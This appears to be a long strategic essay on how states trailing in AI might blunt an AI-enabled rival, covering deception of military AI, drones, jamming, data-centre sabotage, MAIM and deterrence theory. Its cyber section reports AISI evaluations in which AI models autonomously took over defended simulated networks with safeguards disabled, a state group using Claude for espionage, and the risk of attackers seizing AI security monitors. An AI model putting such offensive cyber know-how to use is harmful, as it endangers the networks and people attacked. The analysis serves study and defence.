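| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1998 | 45.0% | 55.0% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the pattern to strategy. A direct strategy is meant to defeat the enemy's armed forces, as in a tank offensive or the defence of a border, while an indirect strategy is meant to break the enemy's will, as in guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weak side won 63 per cent when they used different kinds. A guerrilla army that avoids battle can make a conventional invasion last for years, which allows time for the political pressure Mack described to build up.

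Arreguín-Toft's figures show that a larger army or population doesn't guarantee victory, but they shouldn't be applied directly to AI because he didn't measure technology. By his measure, a small state with far better AI than a populous rival might even count as the weak side.

The link between strategy and victory may also be partly misleading, because a movement is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare if it has mountains to hide in and villagers who will feed it, and these would help it win whatever strategy it chose. Many wars are also hard to classify. The Vietnamese Communists fought as guerrillas for years but took Saigon in 1975 with a conventional offensive that included tanks. Jeffrey Record, who studied insurgencies that beat stronger opponents, argues that Mack and Arreguín-Toft paid too little attention to foreign help. China and the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam, and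 a movement without such help usually has a much harder time.

The rise in weak-side victories after 1950 has other possible causes. Many of these wars were struggles against colonial rule, at a time when European empires were short of money and their subjects increasingly wanted independence. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) suggest another cause in *Rage Against the Machines*, a study of 286 insurgencies. They find that more mechanised armies did worse, and argue that soldiers who travel in vehicles have less contact with local people and learn less about who is fighting them. Drones could make this worse by keeping soldiers even further away. But AI that monitors phone calls and recognises faces might supply some of the missing information, so the trend could continue or reverse.

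Even a successful guerrilla war also protects a government poorly. The Taliban lost Kabul in 2001 and did not retake it until 2021, after enormous losses. Knowing that an occupation may fail could deter a leading state from attempting one, but it offers less protection when the leading state can get what it wants without the population's cooperation, as it might when destroying a laboratory or seizing an uninhabited island. Patricia Sullivan (2007) found that powerful states are more likely to fail in limited wars when success depends on the target's compliance than when they can get what they want by force alone.

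## How can a trailing state blunt an AI-enabled force?

A trailing state would rather weaken the leader's attack than lose its capital and fight on as a guerrilla movement. It can target what an AI-enabled force depends on, including sensors, training data, radio links to transmit the AI's findings, electricity, and a steady supply of the weapons the AI directs. It can also create situations unlike those in the training data, which can cause the AI to fail.

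Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example of this kind of failure in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect people while eight marines walked around it. On the seventh day, the marines had to reach the robot without being detected. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

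The marines beat the system without any AI of their own. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* says that AI picks objects out of a cluttered background better and faster than people do, but that opponents can fool it in various ways. The marines' trick wouldn't have worked for long, because the engineers could have added moving boxes to the training data or fitted a sensor that detects body heat. A trailing state should therefore save a new trick for a moment when a short-lived advantage matters.

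| What the force needs | What a trailing state can do | How the leader can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Hide and disperse equipment, build decoys | Combine several kinds of sensor |
| Familiar inputs | Change how its forces look and behave | Retrain the AI on new examples |
| Radio links and satellite navigation | Jam them | Let weapons steer themselves |
| Electricity and computers in the field | Attack fuel supplies and command posts | Keep spares, run smaller models on the weapons |
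| Weapons and spare parts | Use up expensive interceptors with cheap drones | Build cheaper interceptors and more factories |

All of these measures have drawbacks for the trailing state. Weisiger points out that modern firepower makes it dangerous to concentrate forces, so armies spread out, take cover and give up ground to gain time. A small country has little ground to give up, and scattered units are harder to supply or to bring together for a counterattack. A jammer can block the trailing state's own radios, and the leader can locate and target it by its strong signal.

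The leading state's countermeasures have drawbacks too. A drone that steers itself can operate despite jamming, but it has to carry a much smaller model than a data centre can run, and nobody can call it back if its target turns out to be civilian.

### Cheap mass against better weapons

In a January 2026 report, RAND argued that AI could favour large numbers of cheap machines over a few excellent ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 simple robotic fighters defeat 300 superb ones, even though each superb fighter is nine times as lethal as a simple one.

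The result comes from the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. A side's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, while the 950 have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The 950 cheaper aircraft win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

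The side with the simple aircraft might even spend less. According to ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 simple aircraft would cost as much as 202 superb ones, about a third less than the losing side spent.

But the square law assumes that every aircraft can fight at once. If the 300 superb fighters can meet their opponents in two waves of 475, they win both battles and have about 200 aircraft left. A leading state with better sensors and communications may well be able to force its opponents to fight in separate waves. It can also build cheap aircraft. RAND wrote its report for the United States, and the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) quotes the report's advice that the American military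 use AI to exploit mass and deception. Large numbers of cheap aircraft therefore help a trailing state most if it has more factories than the leader, as China does for small drones.

Cheap weapons can also use up expensive defences. A Shahed attack drone, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 by most estimates, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. A defender who uses only Patriots spends at least 80 times as much as the attacker. This can still be worth it to protect a power station, but the defender may run out of interceptors long before running out of money. Ukraine has responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, so the defender can sometimes have the cheaper weapon.

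### Does AI help hiding more than finding?

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that armies will still be able to hide from better sensors and computers, though many analysts expect otherwise. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains the two main reasons.

A trailing state can feed an AI-enabled force false data. Suppose a satellite shows a missile truck in a wood, while an intercepted message puts it in a tunnel. The force hunting the truck must judge which to believe, and intercepting more messages won't help if the trailing state planted them all. Any evidence about which data to trust may also be false.

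The other reason is that the calculation can take too long. Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks between the two pictures, but a well-known shortcut finds the best match quickly. A third picture raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and if the match has to make sense across all three pictures at once, no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Problems like this are called NP-hard, and a faster computer can handle only slightly more trucks.

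The hider has an easier task because it knows where its own forces are. It can photograph them with its own sensors, see what gives them away and test its tricks before the war. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe how a "fog of war machine" could use AI to automate this work. One program would produce fake sensor readings of an object such as a missile truck, a second would try to spot the fakes, and both would improve by competing. The hider could then combine decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment into a picture that the enemy's AI could not interpret. It could also add false details to its genuine radio signals, so that the enemy never collected clean examples to train its AI on.

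Geist and Blumenthal think deception mattered less in past wars because people did it unsystematically. British planners in the Second World War worked in a fairly amateurish way, yet they persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at Calais instead of in Normandy. According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 RAND report, which Geist co-wrote, suggests AI could run such deceptions continuously, for example by moving real units while no satellite is overhead.

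Lin notes that the mathematics applies to the worst possible battlefield, and that ordinary ones may be much easier for the finder. The finder may also need only an approximate answer. A computer might quickly produce a match that is wrong about two of the ten trucks, and a commander could still use it. Geist replies that the hider will try to create the worst cases on purpose and exploit the shortcuts that the finder's software takes. This is plausible, but the hider has to know what those shortcuts are, and the finder will try to keep them secret.

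Other analysts think the side searching for hidden weapons will beat the side hiding them. Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, who worries that sensors everywhere and better data analysis could reliably detect even mobile missiles and submarines. The leading state could also respond to decoys by firing at every possible target. If the trailing state hides 20 launchers among 180 decoys, the leading state needs 200 weapons rather than 20, which is less of an obstacle if AI has made weapons cheap.

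How well a trailing state can blunt an AI-enabled force depends largely on what share of its targets the leader has to find. If a disarming nuclear strike misses one launcher in ten, retaliation from the surviving launchers could be a disaster for the attacker. An air campaign that missed the same share of tanks would still ruin most armies. Geist's argument is therefore more reassuring for a state with nuclear weapons than for one without them.

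Another limit of deception is that it can't hide fixed infrastructure. In Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav troops used camouflage and dummy tanks against NATO's bombers. NATO claimed about 120 destroyed tanks during the war and later reduced the figure to 93, while *Newsweek* reported that investigators on the ground had found only 14 wrecks. Yugoslavia still had to withdraw from Kosovo, partly because NATO could bomb bridges and power stations.

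Successful deception would also make both sides more nervous. Geist and Blumenthal expect that states won't be able to tell who is stronger, because each will know that the others are hiding something. If a trailing state invited inspectors to confirm that it was not preparing an attack, the leader might suspect that the inspectors had been shown a fake. The trailing state couldn't be sure that its decoys would work, because it couldn't test them against the leader's best AI before a war.

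### Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an opponent can adapt. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, it hit 6 per cent of the time. Each shell cost roughly $100,000, so the cost per hit rose from about $140,000 to about $1.7 million. Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine worked at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

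Jamming has also destroyed many drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. One answer is for a pilot to fly the drone most of the way and select a target, then let onboard AI software guide it through the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that a hit would take one or two drones instead of five to ten.

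Most adaptation in Ukraine has had little to do with AI, however. Excalibur uses ordinary satellite navigation. From 2024, Russia got round jamming with drones that receive the pilot's commands through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Both armies also hang nets over roads, and Weisiger mentions such netting, along with targeted jamming, as an example of how each innovation produces a counter-innovation. Even the improvement Bondar reports may be partly due to better pilots, cameras and choice of targets.

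The campaigns against Iran involved more AI, but its contribution is harder to isolate. In June 2025, Israel killed many of Iran's senior officers and nuclear scientists within days. The Associated Press reported that Israel had used AI to search its intelligence, but that spies and smuggled drones had also played a large part. In the campaign that began in February 2026, US Central Command announced that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and its commander later confirmed that AI tools had helped sort the data. The United States also had far better aircraft than Iran, whose air defences had not recovered from the 2025 attacks. There is no similar campaign without AI to compare this one with, so nobody can say how many of those targets AI added.

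Iran had more success using up its opponents' interceptors. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days in June 2025. CNN reported that the United States used 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of its stock, to help stop them. At about $13 million each, those interceptors cost between $1.3 billion and $2 billion. Iran did not win the war this way, but a longer war would have forced its opponents to let more missiles through.

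### How well can AI attack a defended network?

Cyberattacks need no ammunition, so a trailing state can't stop them by outlasting the leader's stocks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks, including The Last Ones, a small company network that can be taken over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

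In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulation of an industrial control network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

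AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

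Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy defended its network with separate sections for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automatic protection on individual machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments, built their own tools and combined what they learned from different systems, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

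In AISI's test, however, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems directly from the start. The test is good evidence that a strong model can beat a carefully built network when no one is defending it, but little evidence of how one would fare against a military network with a capable security team.

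Real attacks have been less impressive so far. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude had supposedly obtained didn't work. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. Both observations predate Astra, so they may understate what a leading state could do now.

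### Protecting networks

Patching closes flaws the defender knows about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to find and fix flaws within hours rather than days. The centre also advised them to disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor. But patching doesn't stop an attacker who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. A trailing state may also rely on the leader's companies for patches, and those companies might stop supplying them in a crisis.

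Segmentation divides a network into parts so that an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. It works only if the barriers are set up correctly, as the faulty router in Zero Energy showed. The strictest version is an air gap, and Weisiger thinks even an AGI would have no reliable way around one. But people still carry files across air gaps. The Stuxnet worm, probably brought in on a USB stick, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems had no internet connection.

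Switching to manual control limits the damage after a cyberattack succeeds. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A country can run its water pumps and railways this way for a while, but it can't guide air-defence missiles by hand.

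A trailing state can use AI to search its own software for flaws before an attacker does. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their public code. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, although the organisations had already known about and contained some of them. The teams fixed all the critical flaws. The AI flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them, so a defender also needs enough skilled staff.

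In the British trial, many models slightly behind the best did about as well at searching code when the teams used them properly, so a trailing state may not need the leader's best model for this work. The Zero Energy results suggest that having a better model matters more for attacks, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time while its successors always succeeded. A state with second-best models might therefore find most of the ordinary flaws in its code but miss those that only the leader's model can exploit.

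AI can also watch for intruders. When AISI let AI agents probe its own cloud systems, its more advanced monitoring flagged their repeated attempts to obtain access rights. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also lists automated response, which could help a defender react before a fast attack spreads. But a false alarm might cause an automatic defence to shut down a hospital or a radar. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report also warns that an attacker who takes control of an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network.

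The RAND report still expects AI to help cyber defence in the long run, because it could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws. But a state can't quickly replace all the existing software in its power stations, banks and warships, so the leader's attacks may improve faster than the trailing state's defences for several years.

### Riding out the transition to AGI

AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed for the United States in April 2026, applies the idea of resilience to a whole country. The United States would aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible, including if a rival got there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A more resilient AI industry would be harder to disrupt, for example by sabotaging data centres, and counters to AI-enabled forces would make aggression less attractive. Frelinger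 and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised as each superpower came to rely on forces that could survive a first strike.

Rideout assumes that a state can survive coming second. For that to hold, the first state to build AGI must not gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and the trailing state must have countermeasures ready before its rival can use whatever advantage it has. The strategy also takes a great deal of money and technical skill. The United States has both, but a small trailing state might manage only the cheaper parts, such as backup power and trained repair crews.

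Countermeasures may arrive too late if AI progress compounds quickly. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the models it tested that spring did better still. If a trailing state needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, the leader's models could by then handle tasks 2.8 times as long at the eight-month rate, or 5.9 times as long at the 4.7-month rate. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the tasks would be 64 times as long. Task length is only a rough measure of danger, but a one-year programme that is adequate at one rate of progress could be useless at a faster one.

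Some Rideout measures would still work even if the leader's AI improved very quickly. An attacker can't hack a switch that isn't connected to a computer, and stored food and fuel stay useful however good the leader's AI becomes. Counters to AI-enabled forces are more vulnerable to progress, since jammers and decoys that worked against one generation of drones might fail against the next. Rideout is therefore a good way to limit the damage from a temporary lead, but it can't guarantee protection from one that keeps growing.

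In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives another reason to invest in resilience. He expects AI to cause repeated accidents and disruption, and he measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus this harm. A country that loses the race to develop the best systems could still end up with a larger net gain if it handles the accidents better. This argument also holds only if the winner of the race cannot defeat everyone else before the harm adds up.

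A trailing state has to start preparing early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. They concluded that they would have needed stronger infrastructure, rapid ways to analyse AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed response plan before the crisis began.

### Pressure short of war

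A trailing state can also take actions too small to justify a full military response. Russia has disrupted satellite navigation around the Baltic Sea for years. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Neither led to war. A trailing state could jam a leader's drones during an exercise or probe its networks. The trailing state would learn how the leader's systems react, and the leader would have to spend more on protection. But each attempt would give the leader new examples for training its AI.

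Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in certain situations. A trailing state may therefore get away with spying and minor disruption but not with an attack on the leader's power grid. Its safety depends on guessing the leader's threshold for escalation, as Egypt's did when it pursued limited aims against Israel in 1973.

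Repeated provocations make a wrong guess more likely. If each of 100 small provocations has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a war, the chance that at least one causes a war is about 63 per cent. The leader may also see a pattern that the trailing state didn't intend, for example if jamming and a network intrusion in the same week look like preparations for an attack. A trailing state that has hidden its forces well will find it hard to prove that they are not about to move.

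AI could leave less time to correct such a mistake. Lonergan warns that a state might punish its rival so quickly that it couldn't stop even if the rival gave way. An article in War on the Rocks compares future crises to a game of chicken with several players, and argues that using AI makes it easier for nuclear-armed states to blunder into nuclear war.

The threshold can also move. Iran supplied weapons to groups that fought Israel for decades without a full-scale war between the two countries. One of these groups, Hamas, attacked Israel in October 2023. American officials said they had no evidence that Iran had ordered the attack, but Israel became much less willing to tolerate these groups, and in June 2025 it bombed Iran itself.

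## When would a state attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a decisive lead?

A trailing state that does not trust its defences may consider attacking the leader's AI programme before the lead becomes decisive. There is no public evidence that any government has carried out such an attack. The reasons to expect one come from the theory of war and from past attacks on nuclear programmes.

### The commitment problem

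War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals would both do better to divide whatever they are fighting over roughly as a war would have divided it. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fight even if both understand this. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can promise to respect today's agreement, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it can demand more. The other side knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

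A state would attack a rival's AI programme to prevent a decisive lead only if the shift in power were large and fast. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival a little each year, but if the shift is sudden, even everything the rising state has today might not make up for what its rival expects to lose.

A decisive AI lead might be this kind of shift. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine how the United States could bind itself beforehand in a way that would hold once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it.

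### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 to the trailing state, with 0.1 of that value in the present and 0.9 in the future. If the trailing state attacks now, it has a 45 per cent chance of winning the whole stake, and the war does it 0.15 worth of damage whether it wins or loses. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.45 − 0.15, or 0.30.

If the trailing state waits, the leader can give it at most the whole of the present stake (0.1) today. Later, it can expect at most a share of the future stake (0.9) equal to its chance of winning a war at that point. This chance is 10 per cent if the lead becomes decisive and 45 per cent if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10, or 0.19, with a decisive lead, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.51, without one.

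A trailing state that is certain its rival will gain a decisive lead attacks, because it expects 0.30 from attacking and only 0.19 from waiting, even though the leader has offered it everything available today. If it thinks a decisive lead is 40 per cent likely, it expects 0.38 from waiting, so it waits. It attacks only when it puts the likelihood above about 65 per cent. In the earlier example, two independent indicators brought the analysts to 64 per cent. A third would take them well past 65, so analysts who mistook three copies of one report for independent evidence could recommend a war.

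The break-even belief is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Belief needed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 65% |
| War costs 0.05 | 0.40 | 33% |
| War costs 0.25 | 0.20 | 97% |
| War costs 0.30 | 0.15 | Never attacks |
| Present and future count equally | 0.30 | Never attacks |
| The leader's later offers take account of the cost of war | 0.30 | 26% |

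The last row changes a generous assumption. A leader that knows war would reduce the trailing state's payoff by 0.15 can offer that state 0.15 less than its chance of winning and still avoid a war. Waiting is then less attractive to the trailing state, so it attacks on much weaker evidence.

Other simplifications bias the model towards war. A real government can wait, gather more evidence and attack later, but in the model it has only one chance to attack. Victory in the model also settles the dispute for good, although a real loser may rebuild. War with a nuclear-armed leading state could easily do the trailing state more harm than losing everything at stake, in which case it would never start one on purpose.

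Sabotage may be a less damaging alternative to war. Suppose the trailing state thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to gain a decisive lead. Waiting is worth about 0.25, so war looks better. But if sabotage would cut the likelihood to 50 per cent, waiting would be worth about 0.35. Subtracting 0.03 for the expected harm from retaliation leaves about 0.32, which is slightly better than war. If the expected harm were 0.05, sabotage and war would be about equally good.

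### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of sabotage. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or fail to control it and endanger everyone's survival. They therefore expect superpowers to disable a rival's project rather than accept a large disadvantage, and they think this prospect will deter each side from trying for a monopoly. In their view, AI superpowers have already reached this position without a treaty.

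The possible attacks range from spying to war:

| Step | Example | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or making chips fail more often | Poor results that may look like an accident |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply | The damage, but perhaps not the culprit |
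| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre | The damage and probably the culprit |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | An open conflict |

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. A state could build underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The world's largest supercomputer would be hard to cool there and even harder to enlarge. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

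They therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Covert sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for an attacker. But if the leading state blames a software bug for its failed training run, it does not learn that its rival will stop it from getting ahead. To deter the leading state, the rival must reveal that it caused the failure, and the leading state's engineers will then look for the way in and close it.

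Delaney divides the argument into claims and estimates how likely each is, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will then delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as proposed.

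His estimates also imply a 17 per cent chance of a much worse outcome, in which China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. These are only one analyst's guesses, but they show that the policy could fail dangerously even if the threat to attack is sincere.

### Red lines and detection

The trailing state may never see a moment that clearly justifies an attack, because AI development has no threshold as obvious as a missile launch. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps. Delaney adds that the leading state could exploit this by enlarging its data centres and training runs gradually.

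Delaney also gives reasons why a vague threat might work. NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no ally ever would. The trailing state could also start with minor sabotage, which would show the leading state what it won't tolerate and leave time to negotiate. These are reasonable points, but NATO and Russia have decades of practice in handling each other's aircraft. Governments have no such experience with attacks on AI programmes, so the leading state might mistake minor sabotage for the start of a war.

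The trailing state must also know what the leader is doing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a situation much like MAIM, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI. They worry mainly that the situation stays stable only while rivals can easily see and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let a foreign government watch and interfere. Companies trying to keep out thieves are unlikely to settle on exactly that level of security.

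A mistake about location could be as serious as one about timing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI there. The attacker would risk nuclear escalation without delaying the project.

Mazarr thinks both sides would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of second-strike capability, because each side must stay ready to strike first. A leading state that expects an attack has reason to speed up its programme and finish before the attack comes.

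Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate these problems. They recommend that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. Inspections would help a trailing state tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial service. But they admit that AI inspection is still speculative, and the leader would have to let the inspectors in.

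### Are data centres easy to destroy?

Iran has shown that cheap drones can put commercial data centres out of action. On 1 March 2026, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS confirmed structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

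AWS divides each region into several "availability zones", separate groups of data centres meant to ensure that if one zone fails, the others keep working. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* explains that the attack took out two of the three zones in the Emirates, more than the system could handle. The outage disrupted several banks, a ride-hailing service and payment companies.

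The damage lasted much longer than early reports suggested. Two days after the attack, AWS described progress in restoring its Emirati sites, and AP judged the disruption limited and local. More than six months later, Hindustan Times reported in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) that Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates were still offline. Markovic (2026) adds in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers in both countries had permanently lost data.

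Iran's attack on an AWS site in Bahrain supports the claim that data centres are hard to protect, but Iran was not trying to stop anyone from gaining an AI lead. Its Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the site because AWS ran American military work there, and AWS declined to comment on that claim. Tom's Hardware quotes an Air Force contractor who said that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States. The attack damaged cloud services in the Gulf, but there is no evidence that it delayed an advanced AI model.

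The Gulf sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones. China would have to strike data centres thousands of kilometres away, and nearly all its missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. The United States might therefore mistake a conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Smuggled drones would avoid this danger, and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 shows that they can work. But a large smuggling operation takes a long time to prepare, and the target may discover it.

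Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The attacker might not need to hit them all, since today's largest training runs depend on a small number of very large sites. But the leader could move its most important work elsewhere. Suppose it has 20 equal data centres and uses five to train its best model. If an attack destroyed ten, including those five, the leader could use five of the remaining ten for training and drop some commercial services. Moving the work would delay it, but not necessarily by the years needed to rebuild.

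A finished model is even harder to destroy, because the developer can copy its files to other sites and the developer's researchers would still know how they made it. An attack meant to prevent a new model would therefore have to come before training ended, when the attacker would know least about what the model could do. After that, the attacker would have to destroy either every copy or the chips the leader needed to run the model.

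Data centres may also become less important. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, better chips and progress in training across many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary. Better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage harder too. The trailing state might then be able to threaten only missile strikes, with fewer useful targets for them.

Delaney notes that computing is currently centralised. Nobody knows how soon that will change, because the largest models still require enormous numbers of chips. Delaney adds that even a successful effort to protect centralised computing would take the leader time and money, which might let the trailing state catch up.

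### How much time does an attack buy?

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best available evidence on how long an attack might delay a rival's AI programme. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started to operate. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The attack prevented that, and ten years later Iraq still had no nuclear weapon. Supporters of the attack argue that Iraq might otherwise have had one when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

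Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to challenge this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French engineers and international inspectors would have made secret production difficult. Before the attack, Iraq had explored ways to get a bomb but had no proper weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which does not require a reactor. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it took a war and intrusive inspections to end the effort.

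The Stuxnet worm caused a smaller physical loss. It made centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Outside experts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around the end of 2009. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American officials thought it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in 2013, citing inspectors' data that showed Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its centrifuges.

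| Attack | Immediate damage | Evidence on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Destroyed a reactor | Closed one route to a bomb, but Iraq pursued another with more effort |
| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates range from almost nothing to two years |
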